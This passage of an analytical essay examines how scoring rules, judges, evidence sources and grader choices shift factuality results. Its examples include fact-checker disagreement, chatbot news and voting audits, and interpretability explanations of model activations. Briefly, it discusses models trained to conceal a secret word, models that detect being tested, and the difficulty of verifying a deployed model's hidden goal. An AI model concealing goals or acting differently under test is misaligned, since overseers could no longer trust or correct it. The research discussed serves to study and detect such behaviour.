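| Remove irrelevant claims | Precision falls by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on Alpaca-Fact |
| Check biographies against the person's Wikipedia article, not the web | Precision falls by about 20 points |
| Take K from a different pool of models | F1@K changes by more than 0.1 |
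| Leave out answers with no claims | FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact rises from 10.1% to 78.1% |
| Extract the claims again | Fewer than half of the answers yield an identical list |
| Replace GPT-4o with another judge | Up to a third of TruthfulQA labels change |

The first two rows leave out FAITH because its answers are too short to compare. Across the untrained model and the other four methods, the highest and lowest precision differ by 7.0 points on biographies and 4.2 on Alpaca-Fact. Without KnowRL, the gap on biographies is 1.3 points. Most of these scoring decisions therefore matter more than the choice of training method.

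The relevance filter changes the order of the models as well as their scores. On Alpaca-Fact, FactGRPO has the highest precision before filtering and ties for the lowest after it, again excluding FAITH. On biographies, the untrained model drops from first to fourth. Most of the gaps between models are small enough to be noise, so the new order is no more trustworthy than the old one. Someone who wanted to show that FactGRPO works could still filter the biographies, leave Alpaca-Fact unfiltered, and report first place on both.

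Changing the evidence source also changes how the methods rank. The person's Wikipedia article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported. FLAME and FactGRPO went from slightly below the untrained model to above it, and FactGRPO's lead was significant. Part of the 20-point fall comes from how little a single article covers. With all of Wikipedia as the source, annotators for *HalluLens* (2025) found only 5% of claims impossible to verify, although the automatic search missed relevant passages 15.4% of the time. Liu and colleagues checked more than 22,000 extracted facts against both stored web pages and live Google results. The share of supported facts followed a similar pattern with both sources, though the stored pages left more facts undecided. Two broad sources may therefore give similar scores even when a broad source and a narrow one do not.

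A judge can fail to find the right passage even when it is available. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), an automated fact-checker lost 17 to 29 points of accuracy when it had to search a full collection of evidence instead of receiving passages chosen by annotators. Tests that supply the evidence can therefore make a judge seem much more accurate than it will be in use.

The choice of K, the median number of claims per answer, changed the scores but hardly affected the ranking. For biographies, K was 5 in one pool of twelve models, because five of them were versions of FAITH and their very short answers lowered the median. It was 29 when a single model was scored alone. The untrained model's F1@K on biographies was 0.442 at K = 5 and 0.331 at K = 29. The methods kept the same order throughout, except that FactAlign and KnowRL, which were almost tied on Alpaca-Fact, swapped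 places. However, K did determine whether FactGRPO's one gain was significant. The gain was significant at K = 20, which Amatya and colleagues had taken from an earlier pool, but not at K = 23, the median after they added the repeated FactGRPO run. They kept 20, which was less favourable to their own conclusion. Chen and colleagues, who call K "semi-arbitrary", avoid the problem by reporting the number of supported claims directly.

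How empty answers are scored has the largest effect, but only for FAITH. An answer with no claims has no defined precision, because T is 0, and Amatya and colleagues score it zero. If they had left such answers out, FAITH's average would have been 78.1%, moving it from last place on Alpaca-Fact to first. The two averages imply that only about 13% of its answers, or 32 of 248, contained any claim, so the 78.1% describes a small and unusual part of its output.

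### Scoring the same answer twice

Running the same grading procedure twice can also give different scores. Amatya and colleagues scored one model twice on 64 prompts, and its F1@100 differed by 1.5 points, more than half the gain they measured for the released FactAlign model. They therefore measured that gain on 190 prompts and scored both models in a single session. Changing the prompts had a much bigger effect. The same model's score differed by about 19 points between the 2024 version of LongFact and the 2026 version they used.

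Other studies have measured how repeatable claim extraction is. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) extracted claims three times from the same reasoning text. Of all the claims found in two runs, an average of 89% appeared in both for one model's text and 79% for another's. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two runs of one model on 50 court judgments agreed less about the legal issues (F1 score of 78.3%) than two human experts did (88.1%). The output varied even though the settings were meant to remove randomness.

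A judge's scores for individual answers can change between runs while the average stays nearly the same. When *ListQA* (2026) ran its judge five times on 9,045 answers from each of three models, between 86% and 90% of the answers received the same score every time, and no model's average varied by more than 0.0017. Random changes in both directions largely cancel out over so many answers, but they cancel less well in small tests. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), which compares two ways of answering questions from a small set of research documents, reports that rerunning the scoring changed 10% to 14% of verdicts and moved overall rates by up to four points.

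Changing the judge can change the average score. GPT-4o accepted 41.6% of the untrained model's TruthfulQA answers as correct, while gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, accepted 46.6% of the ones it graded. FactAlign led FLAME by 1.1 points under GPT-4o but trailed it by 0.2 under gpt-oss-120b. The large losses for FactGRPO and FAITH appeared under both judges.

### Checking the labels by hand

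Two of the researchers labelled the same 300 claims, 50 from each model, without seeing the automatic labels. They had to rely on the search results provided, not their own knowledge. Both decided that 24 of the items were not claims. For instance, VeriScore had extracted bare titles of songs by the singer Mindy Smith and marked them as supported.

The two annotators agreed 78% of the time on whether web evidence supported a claim. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.50. On the claims where they agreed, VeriScore matched their verdict 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.65. This second comparison leaves out the claims on which the annotators disagreed, which are probably the hardest, so the higher figures don't show that VeriScore is more reliable than a person.

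Among the claims on which the annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The annotators, like VeriScore, counted unsettled claims as unsupported, so the search results did support the claims that VeriScore wrongly rejected. If VeriScore accepted 40 of 100 claims, these rates would mean that about 39 of the accepted claims and 21 of the rejected ones were supported, so the true precision would be 60% rather than the measured 40%. The real correction could be smaller or larger because the sample, unlike the full set, contained equal numbers of claims marked relevant and irrelevant.

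The relevance filter made the same kind of mistake. It was right about 99% of the claims it kept and 55% of those it removed, so nearly half of the removed claims were relevant. Removing relevant, supported claims lowers precision too far, so the drop of 4 to 15 points is an upper bound on the effect of real filler. Annotators also had instructions to choose "irrelevant" when unsure, so they may have approved some wrong removals. With 50 claims per model, the audit is too small to show whether either kind of error favoured one training method over another.

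## How human fact-checkers treat statements with several claims

The researchers who audited VeriScore by hand judged one short claim at a time, but journalists who fact-check politicians usually give a single rating to a whole statement, even if it makes several claims. Journalists were doing this long before people began grading chatbots, and scholars have debated the value of these ratings for more than a decade.

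### The dispute over fact-checkers' methods

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, attacked the way fact-checkers choose statements, weigh evidence and reach verdicts. They objected to treating a statement that contains several facts as one fact, and to rating predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the event. They argued that both practices rest on the assumption that facts are unambiguous and need no interpretation. A fact-checker who believes this will think a politician who reads the evidence differently is lying.

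Fact-checkers who agree on the facts can still reach different verdicts when one rating covers several facts. One rumour claimed that members of the US Congress had given themselves a 21% pay raise in 2022. According to Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, the website Snopes rated it False and PolitiFact rated it Mostly False. Both found that salaries had not changed since 2009, but PolitiFact was more lenient because a spending bill had increased the budgets for members' offices. They differed only on whether office budgets were relevant to the claim.

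Predictions raise another difficulty. Suppose a councillor said in 1971 that the new bridge would close the Aldery ferry within five years, and this turned out to be right. Nothing in the council's records could have settled the prediction at the time. A fact-checker could have checked the passenger numbers behind it, but a claim about those numbers is separate from the prediction.

Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had done the selective sampling they complained about, by taking examples from outlets that did not check facts regularly or consistently. Amazeen also objected that they gave no figures to support some of their criticisms, and presented a study in which fact-checkers were highly consistent with one another. Lee and colleagues describe Amazeen's samples as political advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 presidential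 elections.

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, a rejoinder to Amazeen, Uscinski (2015) argued that agreement among fact-checkers does not show that they are accurate, because fact-checkers with the same political biases would also agree. Uscinski added that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future, and had not dealt with contestable claims about the causes of political, social and economic events.

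Uscinski is right that agreement between fact-checkers does not prove their ratings are correct. If each statement has one correct rating and two fact-checkers disagree on 20% of statements, at least one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 10%. It could be higher, because both may be wrong on statements where they agree. They may also have read each other's work. When PolitiFact rated a rumour about the rapper DMX and a COVID-19 vaccine, it cited the Snopes article on the same rumour from three days earlier. But shared bias is only one possible explanation for agreement, and pointing it out does not show that it exists.

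### How rarely two organisations check the same statement

Lee and colleagues collected 11,639 articles from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between January 2016 and August 2022. A program compared the wording of the claims to find pairs about the same rumour or statement. Only 749 of the Snopes claims (6.4%) had a match at PolitiFact.

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, found a similarly small overlap between the statements that PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker examined. Lim manually matched statements by presidential candidates in the 2016 election, and both organisations had checked about one in ten.

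The overlap is much larger for a single, heavily covered speaker. *Cross-Checking Journalistic Fact-Checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found that the Post had also checked 77.4% of the false and misleading statements by Donald Trump as president that PolitiFact had checked. A low overlap therefore partly reflects how many statements there are to choose from, and doesn't show that organisations disagree about any of them.

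The choice of which claims to check still affects any total calculated from the ratings. Snopes rated 28.65% of its claims True or Mostly True, compared with 10.95% for PolitiFact. Lee and colleagues suggest that Snopes puts more emphasis on confirming true claims. Estimates of how often public statements are true would therefore differ greatly depending on which site's ratings were used, even if every rating were correct. Uscinski and Butler's criticism of selection holds for these totals, but it doesn't apply to the individual verdicts.

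### How often they agree when they do

Raw agreement can be misleading when most ratings are negative. Two fact-checkers who gave favourable ratings at random to 28.65% and 10.95% of claims would still agree 67% of the time about whether a claim was broadly true. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. With p_e at 67%, fact-checkers who agreed on 84% of claims would have a kappa of 0.52.

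Lim also reported a kappa of 0.52 for the statements that both PolitiFact and the Post had rated. The figure comes from an early version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017). Lim considered it much too low by the standards of social science. It is close to the 0.50 for the two annotators in the 2026 audit. The organisations mostly agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods, but agreed less in the ambiguous middle of the scale, where a statement with both true and false parts is likely to fall.

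Snopes and PolitiFact gave the same rating to 521 of the 749 matched claims (69.6%), which seems much more reassuring. Lee and colleagues then read the other 228 pairs to find out why the ratings differed.

| Reason for the difference | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Snopes uses finer labels, such as Miscaptioned or Scam | 98 |
| The organisations focused on different things | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
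| Snopes found the claim unproven, and PolitiFact found it false | 13 |
| The ratings contradicted each other | 1 |

The one contradiction concerned the politician Ben Carson, who had written that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose his citizenship. A later rumour was that Carson had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the rumour Mostly True. PolitiFact took it to include any American and rated the rumour Mostly False.

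Lee and colleagues conclude that the two organisations agree closely, with one real conflict in 749 claims, but this count depends on what they decided, after seeing the ratings, to treat as a conflict. They had good reason to set aside the 57 mismatched pairs. For example, Snopes rated as True the claim that five people died during the Capitol riot, and PolitiFact rated as False the claim that only one did, so the two ratings are consistent. The 59 differences of focus are harder to dismiss, because each organisation gave its own rating to essentially the same claim. Excluding the mismatched pairs, these 59 and the Carson case make up 60 of 692 pairs, or about 9%.

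This supports Uscinski and Butler's point that a statement with several facts does not have one obvious rating, although most of these differences were small. There is less evidence about causal claims. Lee and colleagues summarise a 2015 comparison by Marietta, Barker and Bowser in which three fact-checking organisations agreed on whether climate change exists but not on the consequences of the national debt. This fits Uscinski's argument, but the comparison covers very few topics. Some causal claims can also be checked, since the council's minutes in the ferry example show that the worn-out engine helped to end the service.

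### What the same rating can hide

Two fact-checkers can give a statement the same rating for different reasons. Suppose both rate the last sentence of the ferry answer, which says the ferry closed because of its engine and the bridge. One reads the minutes, while the other has only old newspapers, which report that the bridge caused the closure and that the engine still ran well.

| Sub-claim | With the minutes | With the newspapers |
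|---|---|---|
| The engine helped to close the ferry | True | False |
| The bridge helped to close the ferry | True | True |
| Nothing else of importance closed it | False | True |
| Rating | Mostly true | Mostly true |

Two fact-checkers can give the same rating to a statement with three sub-claims but agree on only one of those sub-claims. If each finds exactly one sub-claim false, there are nine possible combinations of errors, and in six of them the two have found different errors. A study that compares only the ratings would count all nine as agreement.

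The pay-raise rumour is the reverse case, in which the fact-checkers reached the same findings but gave different ratings. Agreement between ratings can therefore be higher or lower than agreement about the facts. Lee and colleagues read only the pairs whose ratings differed, so their study cannot show how many of the 521 matching ratings were based on different sub-claims.

A rating scale also leaves the fact-checker to decide how much each part of a statement matters. PolitiFact has six levels, from True to Pants on Fire, and Snopes has five, from True to False, plus its special labels. Poynter (2017), an organisation that trains journalists, called rating "an editorial, not a scientific, method" and warned that editors' standards may gradually shift. It also noted that readers may look only at the rating.

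### Journalists grading AI assistants

Newsrooms have since applied similar methods to chatbots. One of the largest such studies is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers.

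The journalists graded each answer as a whole, without splitting it into claims. They rated it on accuracy (including the accuracy of quotations), sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, added editorial comment, and context, choosing "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know" for each. An inaccuracy was significant if the journalist grading the answer decided that it "could materially mislead the reader".

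To keep the grading consistent, the organisers gave the journalists written and video briefings, with examples of the difference between "some" and "significant" issues. The journalists did not know which assistant had written an answer. Afterwards, a team at each broadcaster checked every issue marked as significant, and a central team reviewed the data again. The organisers did not ask the broadcasters' teams to recheck milder ratings, except on sourcing, so their review was more likely to lower a rating than to raise one. The organisers also did not have two journalists grade the same answer independently, which would have shown how much the result depended on the journalist.

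Some of the decisions were debatable. When ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", the Spanish broadcaster RTVE objected that its article had suggested a lack of "preparation" and called the difference "a very relevant nuance", but another newsroom might have accepted ChatGPT's wording.

Journalists who grade a whole answer can notice when it implies that one event caused another, which tends to be lost when the answer is split into separate claims. For example, Copilot mixed up Elon Musk's resignation as an adviser to President Trump with the argument over whether Musk had made a Nazi salute. The German broadcaster ZDF objected that this wrongly suggested the argument had caused the resignation.

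Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. The table shows how much the comparison between assistants depends on which issues count. The first four columns of figures cover significant issues only. The last two leave out misquotations, which the EBU recorded separately.

| Assistant | Any criterion | Sourcing | Context | Factual accuracy | Factual accuracy, including minor issues |
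|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 13% | 14% | 50% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% | 18% | 45% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 10% | 20% | 51% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 10% | 16% | 46% |

Gemini did by far the worst overall, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, but it had the fewest significant factual errors. Its overall figure comes mainly from sourcing, where the EBU counted an answer with no direct source as having a significant issue. That rule is reasonable for a study of news, since readers need to check where a claim came from. But someone who saw only the 76% figure might assume that most of Gemini's answers got the facts badly wrong. When the EBU added misquotations to the accuracy figures, all four assistants had error rates between 18% and 22%.

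The broadcasters also had an interest in the outcome, because the report calls for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their content. Hiding the assistants' names stops a journalist from favouring one of them, but not from grading them all harshly. Nothing in the published procedure shows that any journalist did this.

The choice of questions also affects the results. In the BBC's part of the study, 37% of answers had a significant issue, down from 51% in a round six months earlier. The two rounds used different questions, and the organisers had to choose the later set further in advance, so it probably contained fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants find difficult. Some of the improvement may therefore come from easier questions.

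Other audits have used several graders for each answer. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* counted an answer as inaccurate if a majority of its testers considered it inaccurate, and about half of the answers met that standard. The voting rule can greatly affect the result. If each of three testers independently has a 30% chance of objecting to an answer, a majority will object 22% of the time, but at least one will object 66% of the time.

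### Tests of voting information

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, several organisations tested what chatbots told voters. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group on extremism and disinformation, published its scoring rule in the most detail. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), it asked six models questions about voting in ten states, in English and Spanish. The researchers wrote a full answer to each question from official sources before they graded any responses.

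They again graded whole answers, using four main labels and a separate one for refusals.

- **Accurate:** the answer is current, correct and complete for the question asked.
- **Incomplete:** the core of the answer is correct, but a voter who followed it could have a ballot rejected, miss a deadline or be turned away.
- **Outdated:** the answer presents an earlier election's arrangements, or a law that has recently changed, as current.
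- **Inaccurate:** the answer contradicts the reference answer, invents a requirement, or presents something conditional as automatic.

A language model first looked for possible errors and omissions, and seven analysts then chose the labels. To test their consistency, analysts independently regraded 300 answers and compared the new labels with the original ones. They also reread answers whose English and Spanish versions had received very different labels.

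This is a clearer rule for partly right answers than asking whether an error is significant, because it specifies the harm that makes an omission count. However, the ISD did not follow it when summarising the results. In English, 29% of answers were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. The ISD reported that 12% could meaningfully mislead users and affect their ability to vote, counting only the outdated and inaccurate answers. By its own definition, an incomplete answer could also keep someone from voting, so the figure should be 29%.

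How incomplete answers are graded also affects the comparison between languages. In English, 71% of answers were accurate, compared with 55% in Spanish, a gap of 16 percentage points. If only outdated and inaccurate answers count as failures, the gap is 6 points.

McQue's NPR report *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned and the firm Dewey Square Group carried out. According to Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. In 5.9% of answers, the problem could mislead a voter, for instance by causing them to miss a deadline or go to vote on the wrong day. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots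 Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes one such error, in which Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan that were too late.

In its October announcement, the nonprofit did not explain who decided which errors could mislead a voter or how it trained them, but it promised a full methodology in November. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Across all the election questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error. Adding answers with misleading claims raised the figure to 10.9%.

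A May 2026 study by Forum AI used an even broader definition of failure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained a factual error.

| Study | Broader measure | Narrower measure |
|---|---|---|
| EBU, news | Any issue: 81% | A significant issue: 45% |
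| Forum AI, elections | Failed on accuracy, bias or sources: 90% | A factual error: 36% |
| ISD, voting in English | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate: 29% | Outdated or inaccurate: 12% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, voting | Outdated or wrong: 13.9% | Could mislead a voter: 5.9% |

In each study, the narrower measure is 40% to 56% of the broader one. All these organisations published both figures, so readers can see the difference, but a headline usually has room for only one.

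NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. Comparing them with search engines required a narrower measure, so NPR counted a response as a failure only if it did not challenge the false story at all. A chatbot that challenged a story but got the correction wrong no longer counted as a failure.

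Large differences between chatbots can remain when the scoring rule changes. In the ISD's English test, 89% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were accurate and complete, compared with 64% from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the test that NPR reported, about one in ten of ChatGPT's answers on voting was wrong or outdated, compared with one in three of Claude's. The two tests differed in their questions, dates and definitions.

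## Grading written explanations of a model's internal state

The groups that tested chatbots on voting rules could compare each answer with an official source. Graders have less evidence for checking a description of what is happening inside a language model. As a model processes text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called an activation. Researchers want to know what these numbers encode, for instance whether they indicate that the model is treating its input as a likely test, but they cannot look this up.

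In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described a way to turn activations into English. They work mostly at Anthropic, and their natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, each made from a copy of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original activation, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average activation, the quality of the round trip is the fraction of variance explained:

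FVE = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²).

An NLA that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Anthropic's reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the paragraphs to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets and guess which features a model would use to predict the next words. They trained both parts of the NLA on these guesses before the main training, then penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style.

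### One explanation, several scores

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The table lists six claims from the NLA's explanation of the model's internal state at the end of that line, with the verdicts a strict grader might give.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The text is light verse | True |
| Someone grabs a carrot | True |
| The line reads "He saw the carrot and quickly grabbed it" | Nearly right |
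| There is a heading, "Foolish poetry!" | Invented |
| Another line mentions a white jacket and painting in summer | Invented |
| A rabbit is coming in the next line | Prediction |

A grader who counts only the two general claims gives the explanation 100%. A grader who counts all five claims about the text gives it 40%, or 50% with half a point for the misquotation. If the grader keeps the half point and also counts the prediction, which came true, the score is 58%.

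The prediction matters most to the researchers because it suggests the model had planned its rhyme. To test it separately, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the explanation. They then rebuilt an activation from both the original and edited explanations and added the difference to the model's own activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the method worked only about half the time. This is better evidence of a plan than any score for the explanation, and it doesn't depend on how a grader treats the white jacket.

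### Themes, names and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured which kinds of claim are most often true. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the checkable claims, sort them by specificity and compare them with the text. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about specific details. The researchers present this result as a chart. A later study of how NLAs depend on their initial training gives the rates as 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for other details. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the original result.

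At these rates, an explanation with equal numbers of each kind of claim would score 39% on average. If half its claims were about themes and the rest were evenly divided among the other kinds, it would score 45%. A grader can therefore raise the score by extracting more claims about themes, without changing the verdict on any claim.

Whether a claim counts as a theme or a detail also depends on how the grader words it. One explanation claimed that a text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a Korean royal chronicle. The text was about Korean historical records but did not mention that one. A grader who records the claim as "the text cites the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*" will mark it false, while one who records it as "the text concerns Korean historical records" will mark it true. Most of the false claims were at least loosely related to the text, so a generous grader could mark many of them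 true by wording them more broadly.

### The case for reading themes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading explanations for their themes and giving more weight to a specific claim when it recurs at several tokens. Anthropic's researchers try to confirm findings by independent methods before fully trusting them, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's summary for general readers.

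Two tests support this advice. In one, the researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that recurred at several tokens were more often true. In the other, they deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. It worsened more when they deleted true claims than false ones and, among false claims, more when they deleted related claims than unrelated ones. These results were noisy for individual texts, so the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on any one claim. Both tests covered only claims about the input text, not claims about the model's reasoning.

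Themes are easier to match by chance than specific details, just as a vague guess about the ferry was. Repetition doesn't fully solve this, because neighbouring activations share most of their context and the same verbalizer describes them all. A phrase the verbalizer uses often could recur whether or not it was true.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that were each trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activation from the trained model's and gave the difference to an NLA. For most words, the explanations named a model's own secret much more often than other models' secrets. But "book", and to a lesser extent "song", appeared often in the explanations for all the models. A grader who examined only the model hiding "book" would have mistaken the NLA's general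 tendency to produce that word for evidence that it had found the secret.

Rewarding accuracy can also encourage vagueness. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used an LLM judge to penalise false claims while training NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the penalty applied throughout training, the explanations contained fewer false claims but became vague and hedged. For example, one source text advertised a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola, while the penalised one referred to a "likely university setting", which is safer but less informative.

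Bazzani and Mossing therefore applied the penalty only in a short final phase, with instructions to give almost no credit for true but uninformative statements. Accuracy improved substantially, and a judge's vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. Their accuracy measure alone would not have revealed vagueness, because it counts the share of checkable claims about the text that are correct, even if those claims convey little.

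Reconstruction may also reveal little about specific claims. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took explanations from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and changed specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time. At the middle of three thresholds, reconstruction got noticeably worse for only 2.1% of 1,517 claims. This is a lower bound, because a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, reconstruction stayed good when the explanations were paraphrased and got much worse when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends mainly on the gist. This supports reading explanations for themes, but it also means that a good reconstruction score doesn't show that a particular name or number is correct.

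Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the deletion test on different grounds, arguing that its results are what one would expect if the reconstructor responded to how close a claim is to the text's subject rather than whether it is true. If training rewarded truth, they add, invented claims should become rarer, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat.

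Šekrst and Geld also argue that the advice to read for themes and then verify them works best in the cases where it is least needed. Researchers can check a theory about ordinary behaviour by altering activations or inspecting training data, but if the theory is that a deployed model has a hidden goal, there may be no known answer to check it against. This seriously limits what NLAs can establish, although a plausible theme may still help researchers decide where to look.

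### Mostly unsupported, but still informative

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) scored the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. An LLM judge split each explanation into claims and compared them with the source text. In a separate test, the judge saw only the explanation and used it to classify the source text in 12 ways, such as by topic, sentiment or tense.

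| Model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% |

The judge could also pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

Both columns can be right because they measure different things. Suppose an explanation makes ten claims about a recipe, and the only true one is that the text is about cooking. Then 90% of the claims are unsupported, but a reader can still identify the topic. Even the false claims may help, since an invented ingredient still suggests cooking. In one real case, the source text gave a singer's stage name and real name. The explanation offered several wrong names, but a reader could still tell that the text was about someone's real name.

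Šekrst and Geld argue more generally that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still include a false claim about it. Reconstruction tests only whether the description identifies the right activation.

High classification accuracy might still come from easy questions. Some of the tasks had only two possible answers, and the judge could answer others from the topic alone. Lek and colleagues therefore added a control using mismatched explanations. They paired similar source texts and wrote a question that the two texts answered differently. For example, one text might say that Alice lent Bob a book and the other that Bob lent one to Alice. The judge had to say who lent the book, once with the explanation of the right text and once with the explanation of its partner. If the explanations conveyed only that someone lent a book, they would help the judge equally.

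For each question, let p be the probability the judge gives to the correct answer with the matching explanation, and q the probability with the mismatched one. The score is the average of

log(p / q),

which is zero if the explanations carry only what the two texts have in common. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three models and found that this score rose from between 0.6 and 1.1 after the initial training to between 1.2 and 2.4 within a few hundred steps. A score of 1.2 means that the correct answer was typically about three times as likely with the matching explanation, and 2.4 means about eleven times. The explanations therefore contained information about the particular text as well as its general subject.

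Most of the score came from mismatched explanations making the judge worse than it was with no explanation. Matching explanations added only 0.3 to 0.5. Some of this imbalance follows from the use of logarithms. Without an explanation, the judge was at chance, or 50%, so a matching explanation could add at most log 2, or 0.69, while the harm from a mismatched one had no limit. For example, if every explanation made the judge 80% confident in the answer that fits that explanation, a matching one would add log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, and a mismatched one would subtract log(0.5/0.2), or 0.92.

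The control shows that the explanations are informative, but not that their claims are true. In the retrained NLAs, the share of unsupported claims grew as reconstruction improved. However, explanations seem able to remain useful with fewer unsupported claims. Lek and colleagues also tried a training method that rewards an explanation for narrowing down the range of possible activations. For Gemma-3-12B, it reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 77.8% to 60.8%, while classification accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 83.8%.

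Lek and colleagues excluded predictions about later text and claims about hidden computation from the support score, because these cannot be checked against the source text. This is sensible, but it means the claim about the rabbit would not have counted. The table therefore doesn't show how often NLAs are wrong about a model's plans or suspicions.

The difference between these figures and the 64% support for themes in Anthropic's study also doesn't show that one grader was stricter. Anthropic's figure is for Claude Opus 4.6 and covers one type of claim, while Lek and colleagues studied smaller open models and all assessable claims about the text. The source texts and judges were different too.

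### What happens when the first lessons are false

Lek and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on initialization, from the study that gave the 64%, 28% and 24% figures. Its researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. One was first trained on Claude's ordinary guesses about what a model would be using to predict the next words, and the other on text Claude wrote after being told to make every statement false. Both then went through the same reconstruction training.

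| Initial guesses | FVE after training | Plausible claims before reconstruction training | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, even though one was about ten times as likely to make a plausible claim. A partial explanation is that Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to make things up, and that word may carry much of the information the reconstructor needs. In another version of the experiment, the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every guess, and training removed it within 100 steps. Reconstruction training seems good at removing text that carries no information, but much worse at removing false claims that carry information.

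Claude Opus 4.8 graded explanations of 1,000 new texts. Its instructions were to score each claim from 0 to 1, to be lenient with partial credit, to give nonsense 0, and to skip any claim whose truth it could not determine. Leniency and skipping undecidable claims both tend to raise scores, so harsh instructions are unlikely to explain the low results. It graded both NLAs under the same instructions, so a change in scoring rules doesn't explain the gap between 7.6% and 0.7%.

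Partial credit makes the percentages harder to interpret. If they are average scores, 7.6% could mean that 76 claims in 1,000 were entirely true or that 152 were half true. The difference matters to a reader deciding whether to trust an explanation.

The 7.6% is close to the 7.4% of claims that Lek and colleagues found supported for Anthropic's released Qwen NLA. But when they trained their own Qwen NLA, 16.3% of its claims were supported. The three NLAs had different training data, so these figures don't establish whether one grader was more generous than another. The initialization study also used a small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's standard recipe, so a larger NLA might depend less on its initialization.

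### Changing a rubric and then freezing it

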